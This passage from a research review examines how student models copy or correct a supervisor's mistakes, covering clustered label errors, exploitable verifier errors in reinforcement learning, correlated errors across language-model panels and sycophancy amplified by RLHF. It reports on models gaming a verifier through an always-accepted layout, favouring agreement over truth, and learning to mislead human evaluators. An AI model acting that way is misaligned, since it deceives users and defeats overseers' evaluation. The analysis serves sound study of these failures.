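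Comparing two students trained on the same labels gives stronger evidence. The bag-of-words student, which sees only word counts, scored exactly as well as the rule in both classes, 89.5% and 67.1%, so it apparently copied every mistake. It could learn the task, since it reached 84.9% overall when trained on true labels, not far below the 89.4% of the student with the SentenceBERT representation. When trained on the same wrong labels for negative reviews, the SentenceBERT student removed more than half of the errors. Both students saw the same mistakes, so whether a student corrected them depended on its representation, as the theory predicts.

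### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

The most recent work on error structure is about a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes answers to a problem, an automatic verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The verifier is the supervisor and the model is the student. Verifiers make mistakes, particularly when they are language models.

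*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, separates errors much as the tests on weak labels do. An error is random if it depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

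The effect on the reward is easy to work out. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong answer earns ρ⁺, so being right is worth

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more than being wrong. With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, a correct answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. The advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the model still does best by answering correctly.

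Now suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers because 20% of them use a layout that it always accepts. The error rates at the start of training are the same as before. But a model that always uses this layout gets a reward of 1 for every answer, right or wrong, while a model that answers correctly in other layouts gets 0.9, so training favours using the layout over answering correctly. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the model can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

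This goes further than is possible with a fixed set of weak labels, where a cluster of mistakes covers a constant share of the inputs and the student can at most copy it. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that get judged, so it can move more of its answers into the region where the supervisor is wrong, until a cluster that covered very few answers at the start covers most of them.

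*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests such errors directly. Earlier experiments on verifier mistakes mostly flipped rewards at random, and their conclusions depend on the errors being random. The new experiments use arithmetic problems, whose true answers are always known, so the error rate and error pattern can be set separately and the model's behaviour tracked through training. The paper concludes that developers need to judge verifiers by more than their overall error rate. This extends the main lesson of the 2023 tests to a newer form of training, though the errors were again planted.

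*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares several noise structures and model families at fixed training budgets. Its results are consistent with an earlier prediction that noise mainly affects how fast a model learns, as long as the noise leaves the reward informative. The arithmetic above suggests the same for random errors, because they shrink the advantage of correct answers without reversing it. The two studies are compatible if the noise in this one gave the models nothing to exploit.

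*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cites a 2025 finding that Qwen models, a family of open language models, could learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals. In any of these experiments, a model that improves under a faulty supervisor has not necessarily learned to correct the supervisor's mistakes. It may already have been able to do the task, like the student in section one that was 30 points ahead of its supervisor before any training on weak labels.

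### Where a mistake sits and how easily a student learns it

The experiments agree that students largely undo random errors and largely copy errors that they can read off an obvious feature of the input. Between these extremes, there are two competing explanations for why a student might copy a mistake. The neighbourhood explanation is that the surrounding inputs in the student's representation are also mislabelled. The other is that the rule generating the mistake is simple to learn, wherever the affected inputs lie in the representation.

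In nearly every test, both explanations predict the same result. Random flips are scattered in any representation and follow no learnable rule. A linear supervisor on the student's own features makes mistakes that form a solid block, and the student can express them with one set of weights. Putting the opinion in the prompt makes the weak label trivial to learn and also separates each mistake from correct labels in its own class.

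However, one explanation can apply without the other. Suppose every input has a score, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true answer is "yes" when the score is positive. Suppose also that two supervisors are each wrong on 20% of inputs. One is wrong on the borderline cases, with scores between −0.2 and 0.2, and the other on the clearest cases, with scores below −0.8 or above 0.8. Both supervisors' mistakes fill unbroken ranges of scores.

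Now compare two students. One gives each input the majority label among its close neighbours on the line, and it copies both supervisors' mistakes in full. The other can only choose a single cut-off and answer "yes" above it:

| Supervisor's mistakes | Error of the neighbour-voting student | Error of the cut-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases | 20% | 10% |
| Clearest cases | 20% | 0% |

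The cut-off student fits the first supervisor best by moving its cut-off to −0.2 or 0.2, which copies half of the mistakes. It fits the second supervisor best by leaving the cut-off at its true value, zero. The mistakes are equally clustered in both cases, but the results differ because this student can express part of the first pattern and none of the second.

The two label sets that Burns and colleagues built from the ceiling model's confidence resemble these supervisors, so they come closest to distinguishing between the explanations. But confidence is a single number, and inputs with similar confidence may lie far apart in the full representation. Burns and colleagues describe the kinds of error they aimed for as noise, bias that is easy to model, bias that is hard to model, and adversarial bias. These differ in how hard the errors are to learn, and Burns and colleagues did not measure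 where the mislabelled inputs lay.

Measuring how clustered the mistakes are would also be difficult, because fine-tuning changes how the student represents the inputs. On a selection of language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy using the student's original representation. After Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the student on weak labels, a new linear classifier trained on true labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for a student fine-tuned on true labels. Fine-tuning on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the representation, although the student's own answers were less accurate than the new classifier's. Mistakes that are clustered before fine-tuning may therefore be scattered afterwards, or the reverse.

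Lang and colleagues looked at neighbours but could not vary the rule's mistakes. Liu and colleagues changed the share of unusual photographs that the supervisor had to label, which probably changed both how many labels were wrong and where the wrong ones fell. The comparison between the two film-review students keeps the mistakes fixed and changes the representation, but the bag-of-words student differs in two ways at once. Its features include the two words that the rule counts, so the mistakes are separated from the correct labels in its representation and are also as easy to learn as possible.

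## Can checks, extra labels or extra labellers reveal a mislabelled region?

In the example of the ring with the island, the supervisor labels 80 connected inputs positive and a separate group of 20, the island, negative. All 100 inputs were truly positive, so the island's labels were wrong. But the island could just as well be truly negative, and then the supervisor has made no mistakes. The inputs, the links between neighbours and the weak labels are the same in both cases.

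A training procedure that receives only these data has no way to respond differently to the two cases. Whichever student it produces will be right in one and wrong in the other:

| Student | Disagreement with the supervisor | Error if the island is positive | Error if the island is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the island negative | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Labels the island positive | 20% | 0% | 20% |

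If the student labels part of the island one way and part the other, its error rates on the island in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one case it gets at least half of the island wrong. A larger student, a different objective or more inputs of the same kind would not help.

So if a student does correct an isolated region, the information must come from outside the training data, most obviously from pretraining. Suppose the region consists of reviews in a slang that the other reviews never use. A student pretrained on web text may have learned which slang words are praise from examples that appeared alongside star ratings. This works only because the ratings would have been different if the slang had meant the opposite.

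So a student may still succeed on an isolated region without the expansion guarantee, but that success can't come from the weak labels or their neighbours.

The row is different because a fully consistent student corrects it, but the data alone don't settle that case either. If the 20 inputs in the row were truly negative, the same student would get all 20 wrong. Only the assumption that neighbours share a class rules this out, since a negative row would leave eight inputs with neighbours from the other class. Similarly, assuming the expansion condition of Wei and colleagues means assuming that the island is negative, because the condition requires correct labels to be in the majority on every island.

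### The same argument with numerical predictions

Li and Cai prove a version of this for supervisors that predict numbers and students that learn a linear function. In their example, three independent coin flips u, z and v describe each input, and each is worth +1 or −1. Two supervisors predict

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The truth is either u/2 + v or its exact opposite. The student can represent u and z but not v, so training on g₁ gives a student that predicts 2u + z. The average squared errors are:

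| Truth | Supervisor g₁ | Student trained on g₁ |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on g₁ makes the predictions worse in one case and better in the other, and training on g₂ does the reverse. A developer without true labels could not tell the two cases apart, because the inputs, both supervisors' predictions and any number of trained students would be identical in both. Any rule for deciding whether training on g₁ will help is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. The student is also capable, since after training on true labels its error would be 1, lower than either supervisor's in both cases.

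Knowing the supervisors' error rates is not enough to tell whether a student will improve on them either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two supervisors have each learned the best function that their own features allow. The true function also contains a component that neither supervisor can express, and its sign is unknown. Each supervisor has an error of 5 whether the sign is positive or negative, but a student trained on one of them has an error of about 4.8 if it is positive and 7.5 if it is negative.

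### Confidence, agreement and consistency

Developers can measure, without any true labels, how confident a student is, how often it disagrees with its supervisor and whether it gives similar inputs the same answer. The ring illustrates these measurements for a student that follows the neighbourhood vote. This student's confidence in an answer is the share of the five votes that went to it.

| | Scattered | Row | Island |
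|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes left after the vote | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Inputs where student and supervisor disagree | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs with a neighbour the student labels differently | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The student that makes no mistakes is the least confident and disagrees most with its supervisor. On the island, the student gets 20 inputs wrong, but it is certain of every answer, perfectly consistent and in full agreement with the supervisor. Its confidence, consistency and agreement would be the same if the island's labels were correct.

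On the row, the checks find eight inputs that have a neighbour with a different label. Four of those eight are mislabelled, so anyone who looked up their true labels would discover the edges of the cluster. Without true labels, however, these edges look like ordinary boundaries between two classes.

Disagreement with the supervisor is more useful when the student has learned something relevant in pretraining. If such a student labels the whole island positive, it disagrees with the supervisor on 20 neighbouring inputs. That is a good reason to examine the region, but the developer still can't tell from it whether the student or the supervisor is wrong.

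### Measuring expansion takes true labels

A developer might instead try to check, before any training, whether the mistakes have enough correctly labelled neighbours. But expansion, as Lang and colleagues define it, is defined from correctly labelled inputs to mislabelled ones, so measuring it requires knowing which are which. On the ring with the island, the same weak labels are compatible with the island being positive or negative. Expansion fails if the island is positive, while if it is negative there are no mistakes for the theorem to correct.

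Lang and colleagues prove that their estimate of c is unlikely to be much too high, with a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of mislabelled examples. Collecting 100 mistakes from a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time takes about 500 true labels. Even with those labels, checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

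Lang and colleagues present the measurement as a way to gather evidence that their assumptions hold on real data, not as a step in training.

### Five labellers and a majority vote

Collecting more labels from a fixed rule only repeats its mistakes. A language model may vary its answers, but a majority vote over repeated samples settles on its most common answer, which is wrong in a mislabelled region.

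A second labeller could break the tie on the island, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. Most methods for combining labellers rely on this. Suppose five labellers are each wrong on 20% of inputs with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong together:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote cuts the error from 20% to 5.8%.

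Now suppose that 10% of the inputs fool all five labellers, and that each is still wrong on 20% overall. On the remaining 90% of inputs, each labeller is wrong about 11% of the time, and if those mistakes are independent the majority is wrong on about 1.2% of them. The vote's total error is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.012 ≈ 0.11

About nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes lie in the shared region. More labellers remove the other tenth and leave the shared region as it was:

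| Number of labellers | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if 10% of inputs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

Each labeller has the same accuracy in both columns, so a developer who knew only the individual error rates could not tell which column applied.

If the shared region is also a cluster in the student's representation, the vote has removed the mistakes that the student could probably have corrected anyway. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students corrected random label flips without help.

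When labellers share a mislabelled region, keeping only the labels on which all five agree raises the error rate in the student's training data. All five agree on about 60% of inputs, and about 17% of those labels are wrong, compared with 11% of all majority labels. If the labellers' mistakes were independent, only about one unanimous label in a thousand would be wrong. Where the labellers disagree, the majority label is more reliable, at about 97% correct. Sending only the disputed inputs to an expert would leave the shared region uncorrected.

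Li and Cai give a general reason why comparing supervisors cannot reveal the errors they share. Each supervisor's prediction is the truth plus an error, so subtracting one prediction from another cancels the truth and any part of the error that both share, leaving only the difference between their errors.

### Panels of language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much real labellers share errors, using a panel of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the truth.

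The study measures dependence by converting the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters. For k voters whose mistakes have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The example with five labellers and a shared region has a correlation of 0.44, close to what Kohli measured.

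All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns and sensitivity to difficult items. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature or the use of step-by-step reasoning did not remove the dependence between the models' errors.

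The shared mistakes also followed a pattern. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from models predicting "contradiction" too readily, although only 16.5% of all items had that label. A tendency shared by every model is likely to produce clustered mistakes.

Kohli tried to count the votes better by weighting the models by accuracy, and by using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each labeller's reliability from how the labellers agree and disagree. Across all the datasets in the study, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, even when they could use the correct answers. Methods that infer reliability from agreement are particularly weak in a shared region, because the labellers all agree there and so look reliable.

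Some of the "mistakes" may be defensible readings. A third of the items came from those on which the 100 people disagreed most, where the majority answer is an unreliable standard of truth. This probably makes the models' shared error rate look higher than it is, although it can't easily explain the wrong answers on items where people mostly agreed. The same formula gives human annotators on the study's three main datasets between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

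*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results in an unrelated field. On its benchmark of multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers without supervision can recover these correct answers, but it reports results only for majority voting. Picking the best single model would also require the answer key.

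### Similarity between supervisor and student

On an isolated region, correction depends on the student having learned something in pretraining that the supervisor did not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* offers a way to measure this before training, with a score called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

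Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of two-option questions would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they make all the same mistakes, they agree on every question and CAPA is 1. If they are never wrong on the same question, they agree on 60% of questions and CAPA is −0.25. For any two of the labellers who share the 10% region, CAPA is 0.44.

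Measuring the observed agreement takes no true labels, but the chance agreement depends on how often each model is right, which a small random sample with true labels can estimate. For two-option questions, the two error rates and the disagreement rate then give the number of shared mistakes, by the same formula that counts the mistakes a student copies, but they don't show which inputs those mistakes are on.

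The paper's weak-to-strong experiments paired supervisors of one to three billion parameters with students of seven to nine billion. Students gained more from training on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models. Controlling for that gap shrinks the correlation to −0.35, which is modest but statistically clear. The paper notes that showing that dissimilarity causes the gain would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

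The average accuracies show where the gains came from:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

These averages give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 46%. On test inputs where the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes that it was able to correct.

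Where the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. The paper overstates the case by attributing this entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. There were only two possible answers, so the weakly trained student was right whenever it disagreed with the other student on these examples, even if it disagreed by chance.

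The same kind of dependence arises when another model checks a student's answers. In the paper, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

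### Are models becoming more alike?

*Great Models Think Alike* also compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, sorting the models into five groups by accuracy. In the more accurate groups, models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a question. The average was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 12.7%. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13 percentage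 points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only about 2 points.

Shared mistakes could look more common than random choice would predict even if the models had little else in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which makes random choice a lenient comparison. The answer key may also contain errors, and accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions for giving the same correct answer.

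A later study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), accounts for wrong options that attract many models. It compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated how often each pair would share a wrong answer by chance, based on how often the other 36 models did so on the same question. The average pair still shared wrong answers more often than estimated.

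They then tried to predict, without using the benchmarks, which pairs of models fail together. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts, separately and in pairs. Compressing two texts together saves space if they contain similar sequences. They corrected for how often each character appears to get a measure of how differently two models write.

Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average excess of shared wrong answers over chance fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A standard measure of difference in meaning did not predict shared wrong answers. The compression measure predicted them only weakly, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and accuracy.

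A developer could, without any true labels, use such a measure to choose labellers whose mistakes overlap less. But even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance, and the measure does not show which inputs they fail on.

### How many clean labels an audit needs

Finding a shared region takes clean labels, a small set known to be right. The simplest method is a random audit, in which a developer draws inputs at random, obtains their true labels and compares them with the weak ones. If a region holds a share p of all inputs, then the chance that n random draws miss it completely is

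(1 − p)ⁿ

For a region with 2% of the inputs, 149 clean labels bring that chance just below 5%. The number required is roughly 3/p:

| Share of inputs in the region | Clean labels for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are optimistic, because finding one wrong label from a region does not reveal the region. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, an audit of 149 inputs finds about 30 wrong labels on average, and about three of them come from the 2% region. The developer still has to notice that those three belong together. The audit also has a 43% chance of finding fewer than three, and the developer would have to audit 313 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least three.

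Mislabelled regions are harder still to find when there are several small ones. If 50 regions hold 2% of the inputs each, 149 random labels miss two or three of them on average, and the developer doesn't know which. Li and Cai prove that, for a student choosing between supervisors, the unavoidable loss from unsampled regions has the form of a sum over regions. Each region contributes its share of the inputs, p, times the square of the largest value the truth could take there, times (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n random labels all miss the region. A rare region can therefore dominate the loss if mistakes there are large enough.

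It can take far fewer clean labels to answer the broader question of whether training on a given supervisor's labels would help on average. Li and Cai calculate that the number needed grows with the noise in the clean labels and with the inverse square of the gain or loss to be detected, so halving the gain quadruples the number of labels. In their simulations, deciding this for a set of supervisors at once, with a 90% chance of getting every answer right, took 100 to 110 labels when the supervisors were duplicates of each other. When the supervisors were unrelated, it took 175 labels for two and 749 for 256. The average reveals little about a small region, though, because mislabelling the whole of a 2% region adds only two points to the supervisor's overall error rate.

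An audit needs fewer labels if the developer can see where to look. The island on the ring is visible without any labels, because no chain of neighbours connects it to the other inputs. If all its inputs share a class, one clean label from the island shows whether the supervisor is right about it, whereas random sampling needs 14 labels for a 95% chance of reaching it. For a cluster joined to the rest of its class, the developer can start with the inputs at which neighbours have different labels. This requires a representation that separates the mislabelled region from its surroundings. For example, a developer who groups film reviews by the kind of praise they contain would spread the mislabelled horror reviews over every group.

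All these numbers depend on the auditor's labels being right. Li and Cai point out that clean labels with an unknown systematic error identify only the truth plus that error. If the auditor reads the inputs in a region the same way the supervisor does, the auditor will confirm every wrong label there, however many inputs are sampled.

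## Are human supervisors' mistakes clustered, and do models learn them?

Most of the experiments so far used small models or hand-written rules as supervisors. If people supply the labels, a student's ability to correct their mistakes depends on whether those mistakes are random or clustered on certain inputs, and on whether other people make the same ones.

### Fifty thousand small pictures

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) investigated this by paying online workers to relabel the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of animal and vehicle with known correct labels. (The first author is not the Wei of the self-training theorem.) Three workers labelled each picture. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and at least one of the three was wrong on 40% of the pictures.

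Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the workers' mistakes depended on anything besides a picture's true class. They used the representations of a network trained on the correct labels to divide each class into five clusters of similar pictures, then counted how often workers gave each label in each cluster. For comparison, they made synthetic labels with the same overall rate of each confusion, but in which the chance of each mistake depended only on the picture's true class.

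In the synthetic labels, the five clusters of deer pictures had nearly the same mix of mistakes. In the human labels, the mix varied from cluster to cluster by more than chance would plausibly explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). Human mistakes on these pictures therefore depend on the input, in a representation that places similar pictures close together. But the test doesn't show how large the variation is, or whether wrong labels outnumber correct ones in any region.

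The workers also shared mistakes. All three agreed on 60.3% of the pictures and were all right on 59.8%, so they chose the same wrong label for about 0.5%, or 240 pictures. If they had made mistakes independently and chosen evenly among the wrong answers, they would have done so for about three pictures. Part of the excess arises because some wrong answers, such as "automobile" for a truck, are more tempting than others.

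On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 finer classes, one worker labelled each picture and 40% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A student that treats all streetcars alike and follows the most common label would learn the wrong name for the whole class. Some of the disagreements are not really mistakes, though. In one typical case, the picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish" and the worker chose "man".

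### Equal error rates, unequal students

Wei, Zhu and colleagues then trained the same image network on the human labels and on the matched synthetic ones:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy with human mistakes | Test accuracy with synthetic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
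| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With correct labels, the network reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

After training on one worker's labels, 17% of which were wrong, the network was wrong on 15% of test pictures. After training on the synthetic labels, which contain the same confusions at the same rates, it was wrong on only 9%, so the gap comes from which pictures are mislabelled. The network also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong synthetic ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to people making their mistakes on ambiguous or misleading pictures.

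The accuracy gap between training on human mistakes and on synthetic ones is only about one point on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 it depends on the training method. Divide-Mix, which first separates out examples with suspicious labels, reached 92.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 labels that were 40% wrong, and did almost equally well with synthetic mistakes. So mistakes that a network learns under plain training may still be correctable. The network was also an ordinary image classifier, and was not claimed to be more capable than the workers who labelled its training images.

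### Item, annotator and occasion

A person may mislabel an input because the input is confusing, because that person tends to read such inputs in a particular way, or because of a moment's inattention. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these sources with a model adapted from psychological testing. In simplified form,

log-odds of an error = constant + item + annotator + occasion

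The item term is the same for everyone who labels the input. The annotator term is the same for a given person across inputs, and the occasion term covers whatever varies between sittings.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them.

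Measured against the consensus label, errors depended more on the item than on the annotator or the occasion. A difference of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of an error by about 2 for items, 1.35 for annotators and 1.25 for occasions. Ambiguity was the item property that mattered most. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. Sentence length, shared words and similar surface features explained almost nothing once the model included ambiguity.

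These mistakes would therefore probably be scattered in the representations of a student that only counts words, but they could be close together in those of a student that detects when a sentence has two readings. The ninefold difference in odds partly results from the method, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. Treating the consensus as the truth also hides the mistakes that matter most for the neighbourhood argument, since a label that all four annotators get wrong counts as correct.

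When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if its own annotator later rejected it, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between annotators became large. Annotators rejected their own labels less often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so they seem to have had a definite reading in mind even where others disagreed. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to having several defensible answers than a single true one. In that case, a student that learns one annotator's reading has learned a point of view, which is not necessarily a mistake. But they also warn that annotators can agree for poor reasons, such as following the same guidelines or relying too much on shared words. The study covered only one task and four annotators, so it can't show how common either case is.

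### Preferences for agreeable and long replies

Chatbot developers mostly ask people to choose between two replies to the same request. They train a reward model on these choices and use it to train the chatbot. People make a mistake when they choose the worse reply, and a student can learn such mistakes as a rule if they correlate with a property that its representation contains.

Agreement with the user is the best-studied candidate for a clustered error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses interpretable features of replies to predict which one the rater chose in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

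Agreement is no fault when the user is right, which is why Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also graded whether each user's claim was valid. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples. They applied it to 41,783 conversations from three datasets and calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable:

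| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Visitors to a public comparison site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and many of the largest gaps occurred where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them.

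The errors still appear clustered. In Chatbot Arena, the average preference for replies that agree with the user is modest, but it is nearly three times as strong when the user defends an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, the same kind of request shows a slight preference against agreement, so where the errors cluster depends on who judges and what instructions they are given. The grader measured agreement, not overall quality, so some of the preferred replies may have been better for other reasons.

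Raters' correct choices can also lead a student to rate wrong replies highly. Suppose a student's representation registers whether a reply agrees with the user but not whether the user is right. Replies that confirm false claims are then neighbours of replies that confirm true ones, and a consistent student rates both highly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that raters who reward agreement with valid claims, for good reason, may still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. The separation that the self-training theorem requires can therefore fail even when the raters make no mistakes.

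Length is an even simpler property. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters tend to prefer longer replies and that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length in the preference data. When Burns and colleagues planted mistakes on the longest prompts, students learned them faster than a weak model's natural errors. The bias towards longer replies is hard to remove because a longer reply is sometimes better. According to research that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but it also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer reply.

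### From a tilt in the choices to a habit in the model

A slight tilt in the raters' choices can have a large effect because training on a reward differs from fitting labels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for requests in which the user states a false belief. In their idealised version of reinforcement learning, the model maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The result is that each reply's original probability gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Let w be the average weight of replies that agree with the false belief, divided by the average weight of those that correct it. Their formula then implies

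odds of agreeing after training = w × odds of agreeing before

If raters favour agreement, w is above 1 and increases with the pressure to maximise reward. Suppose w is 1.5 at a low pressure, and that all agreeing replies earn the same reward and all correcting replies earn the same, slightly lower one. At five times the pressure, w is then 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and at ten times it is about 58:

| Pressure to maximise reward | Model that first agreed 30% of the time | Model that first agreed 1% of the time |
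|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 1.5% |
| Five times higher | 76% | 7% |
| Ten times higher | 96% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the amplification almost vanishes when the original model is confident of the correct answer, whatever the user believes. This confidence protects the second model well at low pressure, but the table suggests that the protection weakens as pressure rises, because each increase multiplies the same small odds again.

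Shapira and colleagues also examined reward models that other developers had published. For factual questions that included a wrong guess by the user, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreeing replies scored higher, choosing from more replies made the final answer more likely to repeat the user's mistake. On the other questions, it made this less likely.

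The reward favoured the truth on most of these questions but favoured agreement on a sizeable minority. According to the theory, a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly favours agreement if and only if the raters do, as measured by their average log-odds of preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues didn't check this against the people who had supplied the choices.

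Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. The researchers conjecture that the second reason would matter most where the person who writes a request also rates the replies, because one misconception then shapes both.

Developers increasingly replace raters with language models that grade replies against written criteria, and these models can have a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for desirable qualities. Those for social harmony, for example, rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. For each of 20 such qualities, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on criteria that favoured the quality and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement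 between the two copies was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3 points after 1,000. They had chosen these 20 qualities because they expected them to produce the effect. With 20 random qualities, the difference went in either direction.

### Raters persuaded by wrong answers

Rater accuracy can also change during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how well people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. It reports that training made the model more convincing but no better at the task. The evaluators' error rate on programming tasks rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. They accepted more wrong answers, and on question answering they more often accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence.

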